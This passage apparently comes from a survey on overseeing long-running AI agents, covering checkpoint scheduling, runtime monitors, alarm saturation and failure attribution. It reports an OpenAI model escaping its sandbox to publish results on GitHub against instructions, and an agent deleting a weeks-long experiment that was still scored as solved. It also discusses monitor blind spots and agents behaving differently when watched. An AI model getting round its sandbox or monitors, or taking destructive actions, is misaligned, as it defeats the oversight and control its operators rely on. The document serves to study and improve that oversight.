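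Refusing as few commands as possible at each step can cause more refusals overall. Suppose an agent has run its tests and should next run a security scan, but 90 per cent of the time it tries to release the software instead. The supervisor would refuse it nine times on average before it ran the scan. Making the agent scan before testing avoids this, and in Gu and Zhu's model it reduces the extra refusals caused by premature release attempts from about 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

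### Harmless steps that add up

A rule applied to one action at a time can allow a harmful series of actions. If an agent makes 100 changes, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing serious damage, every change falls below the maintainer's 0.7 per cent threshold for publishing, but the chance that at least one causes serious damage is 39 per cent. Reviewing each change separately might not be worthwhile, but one quick review of the whole batch probably would be.

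A Petri net can catch harm that comes from the number or order of actions. If each payment uses up a mark from a budget, the agent can't drain an account through many small payments. If each release uses up an approval, the agent can't use the first approval to release a second version. An ordinary note marked "approved" doesn't prevent this, because the agent can reuse it.

The net doesn't catch harm in the content of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read a password file and send a progress report can put the password in the report. Gu and Zhu leave this to a separate check of each command's inputs. Monitors that read the sequence of actions can also look for such combinations.

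The date error also passes the net's checks, because the agent edits, tests and publishes in the right order and has one approval for one release.

### When the same action can sometimes be undone

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the situation. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, calls an action "uniformly reversible" if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every situation under consideration. Setting a library's date format to "month first" fails this test, because switching it to "day first" undoes the change only if the format was "day first" before. Someone who recorded the setting beforehand can always restore it, so a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" for the command would be misleading.

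*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own context from its effects on the world. The harness can always delete recent text from the agent's history, which would remove the wrong assumption about dates, but it can't recall an email that way. An action counts as irreversible when undoing it is too difficult or expensive, so its label may change as undoing it becomes harder or easier. Withdrawing a release might be easy after one minute but useless after a million downloads.

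A developer can sometimes avoid the labelling problem by making the action reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests delaying medium-risk actions, for example by 30 seconds, so the user can cancel them. For the date library, the agent could publish a trial version that other people's software doesn't download automatically. If one volunteer's program then read 3 April as 4 March, the maintainer could still fix the parser before the real release.

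## Checkpoints scheduled by cost and error rate

If the date-fixing agent stops only before it publishes, it will have built 88 steps on the wrong date order. The maintainer could limit the wasted work by reviewing the run at fixed points, such as after every 20 steps. She doesn't need a state graph, a list of dangerous commands or an uncertainty signal for this. She only has to decide how many checkpoints to set and where to put them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates both from how often the agent makes mistakes, how long a check takes, and how long it takes to find and redo faulty work.

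### How people look for an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, such as booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. People checked every step of the first task but checked the other four tasks only at the end.

Most of them followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final result was right. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards. People checked the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35, and made a correction in 33.

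Some mistakes were easy to recognise, such as when an agent reported clicking on 4 July as a start date but its screenshot showed 9 July. In five of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. Two of these involved hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, people playing Overcooked could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first error, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

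Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let them take control at any time, but six said they still didn't know when to look.

### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose the user has confirmed that the work is right up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

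The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the finish with the best choice of later checkpoints. If the first error is at m, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes every step from m to j. The work is then confirmed only up to step m − 1, because the agent may make new mistakes when it redoes the rest. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes on its first attempt, which is the same for every schedule.

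For example, an agent might have a two-step task and get each step right 80 per cent of the time. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. Correction time can be left out because the user has to correct each error no matter when the checks happen.

The calculation starts at the end. If step one is already confirmed, the only remaining check comes after step two. Calling the expected time from this point x,

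x = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + x)

which gives 1.75 minutes. The user always spends a minute confirming. One time in five, they also spend a minute on diagnosis and a minute on the redo, and are then back where they started.

The program can now compare the two possible schedules from the beginning of the task. With a check after each step, the expected time y is

y = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + y)

or 3.5 minutes. With one check at the end, the first error is at step one with probability 0.2 and at step two with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected time z is

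z = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + z) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75)

or 2.95 minutes, so a single check at the end is better. If redoing a step takes five minutes instead of one, the order reverses:

| Time to redo one step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.95 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.95 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

These figures assume the user keeps to the same schedule after an error. The two schedules take equally long when redoing a step takes 3.2 minutes. Below that, the extra check takes more time than it saves.

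For longer tasks, the program works backwards in the same way and stores the best next checkpoint for each step, a technique called dynamic programming. A 100-step run has 2⁹⁹ possible sets of checkpoints, but the program only has to evaluate 5,050 pairs of a last confirmed step and a next checkpoint, so it can find the best schedule almost immediately.

Each step can have its own error rate and costs. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which the agent succeeded only 75 per cent of the time on four steps near the middle, and 90 or 95 per cent of the time on the others. The program placed more checkpoints among those four steps. When they made later checks take longer, it spread the checkpoints further apart towards the end.

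### The study with 48 people

They then compared this kind of schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents on an 8-step shopping task, a 12-step image-editing task and a 16-step Overcooked task. The program that set the checkpoints used assumed accuracies of 87.5, 91 and 93 per cent per step, respectively. At those rates, an agent would complete each task without an error about a third of the time.

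Each person did every task both ways, with different content but an error at the same step. The average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54 per cent. By task and by the position of the error, the changes were:

| Trials | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Overcooked | −15.6% |
| Error early in the run | about −29% |
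| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the run | +4.5% |

An early check prevents the agent from building many steps on a mistake. If the mistake comes late, the earlier checks have only taken up time, and little work is left to save. The average therefore depends on where the researchers placed the errors.

The saving also depends on the agent making an error. The comparison covers 144 pairs of trials, three for each person, and the agent made a mistake in every one. Each person also did one trial without an error, but only so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. The 13.54 per cent is therefore a saving in runs that go wrong, and extra checks can only lengthen runs that go well. If the agent went wrong in one run out of ten, 4 extra seconds in each of the other nine would cancel out a saving of 36 seconds in that run. That is less than the 10 seconds Zhou and colleagues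 allow for one confirmation in some of their simulations.

The program would schedule fewer checks for such a reliable agent. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a checkpoint after nearly every step if the agent was right 70 per cent of the time or less, but placed only one, at the end, if the agent was right 99 per cent of the time.

Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Only a minority felt that the intermediate checks disrupted their work. People may have liked them partly because each confirmation took 38 per cent less time, since they had to think about only the most recent steps.

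Their sense of when checks were needed didn't always match the agent's performance. Many considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks there, although agents often failed at it. This is a reason to schedule checks by measured error rates.

The study has several limits as evidence about long runs:

- The agents were simulations with fixed errors and timings, and the runs lasted about four minutes.
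- People compared the schedule only with a check at the end, not with evenly spaced or random checks.
- About 78 per cent of the measured time was the agent working while the person waited. A maintainer whose agent runs for hours will do something else in the meantime, so for her a saved minute of waiting is worth much less than a minute of attention.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses human review of agents' code, makes a similar complaint about the evidence more broadly. It notes that nearly all of the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work through long tasks.

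### How far apart the checks should be

The program needs to know how many steps the run will have, which nobody can say in advance for a coding agent. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the length of the run. They assume that a check comes after every k steps and catches any error, and that the agent then repeats the whole segment. For a run of n steps, the expected total is

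T(k) = (n / k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k

where c is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. There are n / k segments. Each attempt at a segment takes k steps and a check, and on average it takes 1 / (1 − ε)^k attempts to get through one without an error. When checks are cheap and errors are rare, the best interval is roughly

k* = √(c / ε)

This is a version of J. W. Young's rule for how often a long computation should save its progress.

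Suppose the date-fixing agent takes 30 seconds per step, a check takes the maintainer two minutes (so c = 4), and 1 per cent of steps contain an error. The square root gives 20 steps, and the exact formula gives 18. For a run of 100 steps, the totals are:

| Steps between checks | Expected total, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 505 |
| 10 | 155 |
| 20 | 147 |
| 25 | 149 |
| 50 | 179 |
| 100 | 284 |

Any interval from 10 to 25 steps makes the run at most about 6 per cent longer than the best interval would, so she doesn't need precise estimates. But overrating the agent is worse than underrating it. If she checks every 20 steps and the true error rate is 0.25 per cent, the run takes about 4 per cent longer than with the best interval. If the true rate is 4 per cent, it takes about 31 per cent longer.

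This only works if a check takes about the same effort however many steps it covers. When the effort is proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If the maintainer has to read every command, waiting saves her no reading and lets errors spread. She benefits from longer intervals if she can judge the work from its current state, for example by running the parser on a few dates.

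Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which the model got about 5 per cent of steps wrong. A program checked the answers without error, and the researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals they tried, the best were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. The predictions held even though the formula assumes a constant error rate and the actual rate varied sharply along the chains. However, arithmetic is easy to check because each answer is plainly right or wrong.

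### Whether the exact places matter

Zhou and colleagues also simulated random checkpoints, where every step had the same chance of being checked. They tried many probabilities, with 5,000 runs for each. Too few checks led to long redos, and too many took up time. The program's schedule was slightly better than the best random one in all three tasks, with the same number of checks.

When every step is equally risky, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right number of checks, and their exact placement adds little. The program's schedule should have a larger advantage over random checks when some steps are much riskier than others and the program has information about which ones, but the simulations don't measure how much larger.

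An experiment with automated reminders also found little difference between two timings. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reminded coding agents to check their own work partway through a run, either right after the agent changed a file or a few turns later. Across seven models, the immediate reminder raised success rates by 3.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while the later one raised them by 3.8 and 3.1 points.

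Having a second model review the finished work before the harness accepted it helped more, by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the design. In these tests, none of which used a human reviewer, who did the checking mattered more than exactly when the reminder came.

### Learning which steps are risky

To space checkpoints unevenly, the maintainer needs an error rate for each part of the run. She can't get these rates from the final results of earlier runs, because the share that succeeded gives at best an average error rate and doesn't show which steps cause the failures.

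Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, shows why this can be hard to find out. The theory covers many kinds of process, from chip manufacturing to a language model's reasoning, in which people see how each run ended but not which steps were right. After a faulty step, the situation differs from what it would have been after a sound one. Later steps can blur this difference, because good and bad starting points may lead to similar situations. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, at most η^d survives d steps. The number of runs needed to detect the effect of a step is then at least roughly

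n = 1 / (η^d × Δ²)

where Δ² measures how large the difference was immediately after the step. Solving for d gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the furthest a step can be from the end if n runs are to reveal its effect:

critical horizon = ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1 / η)

With a million runs and a Δ² of 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if each step preserves 90 per cent of the difference, and about 32 steps if each preserves 70 per cent.

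If 90 per cent of the evidence survives each step, tracing failures to step 12 of a 100-step run would take at least 106,000 runs. Also recording whether the work was right after step 25 would reduce that to about 40, because the evidence would have to survive 13 steps instead of 88.

However, some mistakes keep their full effect no matter how many steps follow. Once the date-fixing agent has put the month first, that choice stays in the code and decides the outcome. Somebody who grouped the ten earlier runs at the date bug by date order could see its effect clearly from the final results alone. Emadi's bound matters more for mistakes that later steps partly repair, or whose effects look like those of other mistakes.

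### Even and greedy spacing

The step furthest from the next checkpoint is the hardest to learn about. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checkpoints limit this problem best because they make the longest gap as short as possible. For example, four checkpoints divide a 100-step run into five gaps. At least one gap must be 20 steps or longer, and even spacing makes them all exactly 20.

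Emadi tested this on a simulated 20-step process with three checkpoints. The worst-case error was 0.41 with checkpoints after steps 5, 10 and 15. It was 0.77 when all three were near the beginning or all three were near the end, and 0.69 for one randomly chosen set of steps.

When some steps lose more information than others, a greedy rule uses the fewest checkpoints. Starting from the beginning, it places each checkpoint as late as possible while keeping the total loss since the last one within a limit. The loss at each step is defined as ln(1 / η) so that losses can be added, and the limit depends on the number of runs available to learn from.

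One of Emadi's examples is a customer's path through 50 contacts with a company. Only 60 per cent of the difference survives each of the first 11 contacts, but 95 per cent survives each later one. With 1,000 customers, the limit on total loss is about 5.91. The loss is 5.62 over the first 11 contacts and 0.26 over the next five, so the checkpoint goes after the 16th. The loss over the remaining 34 contacts is only 1.74, so they need no checkpoint. A single check halfway, after the 25th contact, would have been too late, because the loss by then is 6.34.

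The greedy rule needs more knowledge than the other schedules. To estimate how much information each step loses, someone has to sort the situations into a manageable set of states and measure how often each state leads to another. For a coding agent, this brings back the problem of deciding when two situations count as the same, which even spacing avoids.

Emadi's checkpoints also have a different purpose, which is to help people work out afterwards which steps caused the outcomes of many runs, not to prevent harm in the current run. Reviewing the date-fixing run after steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 might help people learn where agents go wrong, but it leaves no check between step 80 and publication at step 100. Zhou and colleagues' schedule always includes a check at the end, but by then the release is already out. Their formula counts only time, and they suggest adding mandatory checks before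 high-stakes actions.

The maintainer could still combine the two theories by starting with even spacing, recording what she finds at each check, and using those records to estimate the error rates needed for an uneven schedule.

### What a fixed schedule misses

With checks every 20 steps, the maintainer would first look at the date-fixing run eight steps after the agent misread the date. If she noticed the mistake, the agent would have to redo only nine steps. The schedule works better here than a trigger based on hesitation, because it doesn't depend on the agent showing doubt.

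But all of these calculations assume that she can tell whether the work is right. Zhou and colleagues' method also treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. If she sees tidy code at step 20 and approves it, any later search for an error will start at step 21 and never reach step 12. More checks may not help much, because if she doesn't think about the date order at step 20, she probably won't at step 40 either. If she had an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing the mistake at each of four checks, she would miss it at all four less than 3 per cent of the time, but the real figure is probably higher.

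A fixed schedule also stops good runs as often as bad ones until someone finds an error, so the share of needless stops is roughly the share of runs that would have gone well without them, as with stops at a bottleneck. At the error rates in the 48-person study, that is about a third.

The schedule can adapt if someone updates its estimates. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the agent's accuracy from a running count of successes and failures. A count that starts at nine successes and one failure gives an estimate of 90 per cent. One more failure would lower it to 9/11, or 82 per cent, while ten more successes instead would raise it to 19/20, or 95 per cent. The program can then recalculate the remaining checkpoints, as it can if the agent changes its plan after a correction. Their study with 48 people didn't test this, because it kept the agents' accuracy fixed.

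Even with updates, the count changes only when someone judges a step. The date-fixing agent starts struggling with time zones at step 45, but the next checkpoint stays at step 60, and it would stay there even if the agent began deleting files at step 46.

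## Monitors that read the run so far, and whether people agree on when to stop

If the date-fixing agent began deleting files at step 46, a second model that read each step as it happened could pause it there, before the checkpoint at step 60. OpenAI has used a monitor like this internally.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents.

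Guards on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps, so the new monitor reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When it raises an alarm, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor needs no state graph, but someone must already have set the constraints.

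OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts of catches, misses or false alarms. It had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so the monitor may not be the only reason those weeks were quiet. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how many there were.

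In the date-fixing run, this monitor would probably not flag anything, because the maintainer set no constraint on the date order for the agent to get around.

### An alarm that stays on

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, compared automatic triggers with people's judgments of when to interrupt a coding agent. There were four kinds of trigger:

- thresholds on a running score, such as "frustration"
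- that score combined with patterns in the agent's actions, such as repeating the same command three times in five actions with at least two errors
- word lists that pick out hedging or going round in circles in the agent's written reasoning
- a language model that judges each action by the instructions given to the human annotators

The score comes from HEART, a program that models how a person's emotions would respond to the same successes and failures. Eight fixed rules turn each action into changes in 18 emotions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One trigger fires whenever frustration is at least 0.7.

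In five runs of 28 to 59 actions, frustration passed 0.7 between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end. The threshold triggers fired on 39 to 83 per cent of actions. In the longest run, the frustration trigger alone fired 47 times. Spending two minutes reviewing each firing would take more than an hour and a half.

The paper's first version attributed the saturation to the agents, saying they showed no sign of recovering from difficulty. Version 2 corrects this. None of the eight rules could lower frustration, and the gradual decay that should have lowered it never ran because the software treated all the actions as happening at the same instant. The agents wrote something that sounded like recovery at 21 of the 218 steps, but the program had no way to register it. The saturation is therefore not evidence about the agents. Any score that can only rise will cross the threshold after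 enough errors and stay there.

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, repeated the test on 20 runs with the decay working. Frustration above a baseline of 0.1 now halved every 150 seconds. To reach the threshold, it has to rise by an average of r per action, where roughly

r ≥ (1 − 2^(−Δt/150)) × (0.7 − 0.1)

and Δt is the number of seconds between actions. If actions are 1.5 seconds apart, r has to be at least 0.004. If they are a minute apart, it has to be at least 0.145. The average rise in these runs was between 0.015 and 0.036, so the alarm should stay on at the first speed and off at the second.

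That is roughly what happened. With a second or less between actions, the alarm came on and stayed on in all 20 runs, but with a minute between them, the score reached the threshold in only one. So the same behaviour would set off a constant alarm in a fast agent and none in an agent that waits for slow tests. Modgil measured a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, but with a small model on small repositories. In a later comparison, a slower commercial harness showed no saturation in its shorter sessions.

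A trigger that fires only when the score crosses the threshold, and not while it stays above, stopped each run at most three times. That number is manageable, but the stops didn't match the moments people chose.

### Language models as judges of timing

For each of the 56 actions in one run, the language-model judges decided separately whether the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it was unsure about. They saw the agent's last three thoughts in one condition and the whole run so far in the other. Modgil scored them against one annotator, who had marked four actions for a pause, five for reflection and two for clarification.

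The score was F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits / (alarms + labels)

It is 1 if the alarms and the labels coincide exactly, and 0 if they never do. A judge that raises eight alarms for a pause and hits one of the four labels scores 2 / 12, or 0.167. With the paper's percentages converted to counts, the results were:

| Judge | What it read | Pause | Reflect | Clarify |
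|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Either | No alarms | No alarms | No alarms |
| GPT-5.4 | Last three thoughts | No alarms | 2 alarms, no hits | 2 alarms, no hits |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole run so far | 8 alarms, F1 0.167 | 18 alarms, F1 0.087 | 13 alarms, no hits |
| Claude | Last three thoughts | 7 alarms, no hits | 13 alarms, F1 0.222 | 12 alarms, F1 0.143 |
| Claude | Whole run so far | 4 alarms, no hits | 18 alarms, F1 0.174 | 8 alarms, F1 0.200 |

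The paper's abstract gives a score range of about 0.17 to 0.40, but the scores in its table run from 0.087 to 0.222. Also according to the abstract, the stronger models raised alarms only when they could read the whole run, but Claude raised 32 alarms without access to it.

Each of these scores is based on one or two hits. The judges raised 105 alarms in total and scored eight hits, while 105 alarms placed at random would have scored about seven. This run therefore gives no good evidence that the judges did better than random stopping. The scores are also unstable. When Modgil repeated one of Claude's tests with identical settings, the number of alarms rose from 6 to 13 and F1 fell from 0.545 to 0.222.

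### Three people and 56 actions

The poor results may be due as much to the labels as to the judges. Three annotators independently reviewed the same run with the same written instructions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far a group's agreement exceeds chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

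Three people form three pairs, so 56 actions give 168 pairs of labels. In 46 of these, one person flagged the action and the other didn't, which is an observed disagreement of 0.2738. Shuffling all the labels among the actions would give an expected disagreement of 0.2874. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874, or +0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

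These results come from one run and three annotators, so agreement could be quite different for other runs or better-trained reviewers. Two of the annotators agreed fairly well with each other, but another pair agreed less than expected by chance. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification and had to start again with clearer instructions.

The annotators may also have disagreed because this run had no right moment to stop. The agent struggled for a while but fixed the bug, so judged by the final result, any stop would have been unnecessary. A run with a fatal mistake would be a better test of whether people agree on when to stop.

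### Agreeing on the mistake

People agree much more about where an agent first went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks. Their agreement on the step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale for two people. Under the narrow definition they used, a mistake had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

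Agreement was lower on longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*, averaging 156 steps, about five times as long as most of Rahman and colleagues' runs. Annotators looked for the earliest decisive error that was never repaired. Two people labelling the same run picked the same step 40 per cent of the time and were within five steps of each other 50 per cent of the time. They were more than 20 steps apart 38 per cent of the time.

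A small difference hardly matters to the maintainer, because stopping the date-fixing agent at step 14 would save nearly as much work as stopping it at step 12. But a difference of 20 steps would matter, because her checkpoints are 20 steps apart.

Even if a monitor always recognised the first mistake, about three in ten of its stops would be needless, because agents repair some of their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that the agent still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake.

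*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a second estimate. It covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of command-line agents, and in 71 per cent of the successful runs the agent made an error and recovered. A monitor that stopped every run containing an error would make about 1,617 stops, of which about 433, or 27 per cent, would be needless. These agents failed two-thirds of the time, so the share of needless stops would be higher for a more reliable agent.

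### Finding the error after the run

In research on failure attribution, a model reads a finished, failed run and tries to identify where it went wrong. This should be easier than live monitoring, because the model can see how the run ended. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent.

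Newer models do better, but still not well. The strongest of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 26.8 per cent of software runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. On the longer runs in *LongRCA Bench*, the best method found the exact step 24.1 per cent of the time and came within five steps 37.4 per cent of the time. Training on human labels seems to help more than model size. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on their human labels, located mistakes better than all six of the much larger models.

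Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ask more broadly what in the history led to a particular action, good or bad. Their benchmark has 1,351 runs, most of them short, which a language model helped to label. One of their methods deletes each entry from the history in turn and measures how much less probable the action becomes. It ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7 per cent of runs. For unsafe actions, the rate was 85 per cent when the cause came immediately before the action and 37 per cent when it came earlier.

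In the date-fixing run, deleting the line with "03/04/2026" might make the month-first parser much less probable, which would lead the maintainer back to step 12. But she would first have to know that the parser was wrong.

### How long an error stays hidden

For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked three steps: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without a message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

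The time for a rescue was usually shorter than the gap between the medians. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, although 44 per cent of runs left at least three steps. The point of no recovery only describes what the agent managed by itself, so a person might still have saved the run later.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a monitor. It read the beginning of a run, without seeing the result, and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The test used 300 failed and 300 successful runs, cut off at various places. When the monitor flagged a run as past that point, it was right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught at most 28.8 per cent of such cases. It flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before that point.

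False alarms occurred in 2 to 3 per cent of the early readings of successful runs. They could add up if the monitor read each run repeatedly. Ten independent readings at 2.5 per cent each would interrupt 22 per cent of successful runs, though the real figure would be lower because the readings cover much of the same text.

The monitor caught 28.8 per cent of cases when given the task's name and core requirements, up from 18.2 per cent with the name alone. For false premises, where the agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked, the share rose from 15 to 32 per cent. False premises were the most common kind of decisive error, at 31 per cent, and the misread date is one of them. But the maintainer's request doesn't include the requirement that would expose that error, so giving the monitor the request wouldn't help. Any trigger that relies on the agent's own text is also weaker if the agent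 behaves differently when watched.

### Evidence that nobody used

The record of a run sometimes contains information that the request leaves out. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through, and the failed answer or the end of the run came a median of 5.5 steps later. In 72 per cent of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

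The date-fixing agent might, for example, open another file that contains "25/04/2026", where the day must come first because there is no 25th month. A monitor that compared this file with the agent's assumption could stop the run, even though neither the request nor the tests mention the date order.

Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of control could have seen each error and reached the state it had corrupted:

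| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed before the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule that stops stalled runs | 40% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

These figures are opinions about finished runs, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Claude made the annotations and no human checked a sample of them, although the step it chose was within one of the human-labelled step in 59 per cent of the Who&When runs. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't measure how often an independent judge would interrupt a good one.

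Stopping an agent does not fix an error if the agent keeps the mistaken belief behind it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief. Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

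The study also found a flaw in Who&When. In 26 of its 58 hand-built runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels still attribute these failures to one of the agents, so scores on the hand-built runs partly measure which agent is blamed for a software fault.

### Outcomes in place of labels

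Researchers can measure what happens after a stop, as in the stepwise outcome table, instead of relying on annotators to agree on the right moment. If help works equally well at steps 12, 13 and 14, all three count as good places to stop. The table also records the harm done by needless help, which a label for the first mistake leaves out. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also tries to avoid labels for individual steps, which it calls costly and often ambiguous, but it aims to find the decisive error rather than the best moment for help.

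Measured outcomes are a better target when the final score is reliable, but it often isn't. Rahman and colleagues found runs that passed their final check even though the agent had destroyed data or made up a result. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so an outcome table would count stopping the agent just before the deletion as unnecessary.

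The same would happen with the date bug if the final score came from the agent's own tests. The wrong release would get full marks, and the corrected parser would fail because the tests were written for the wrong one. The maintainer's two-word answer at step 12 would then appear to turn a success into a failure. To get a useful table, she would have to write down a few dates and their correct readings before the agent started, which would also have shown the agent which number is the day.
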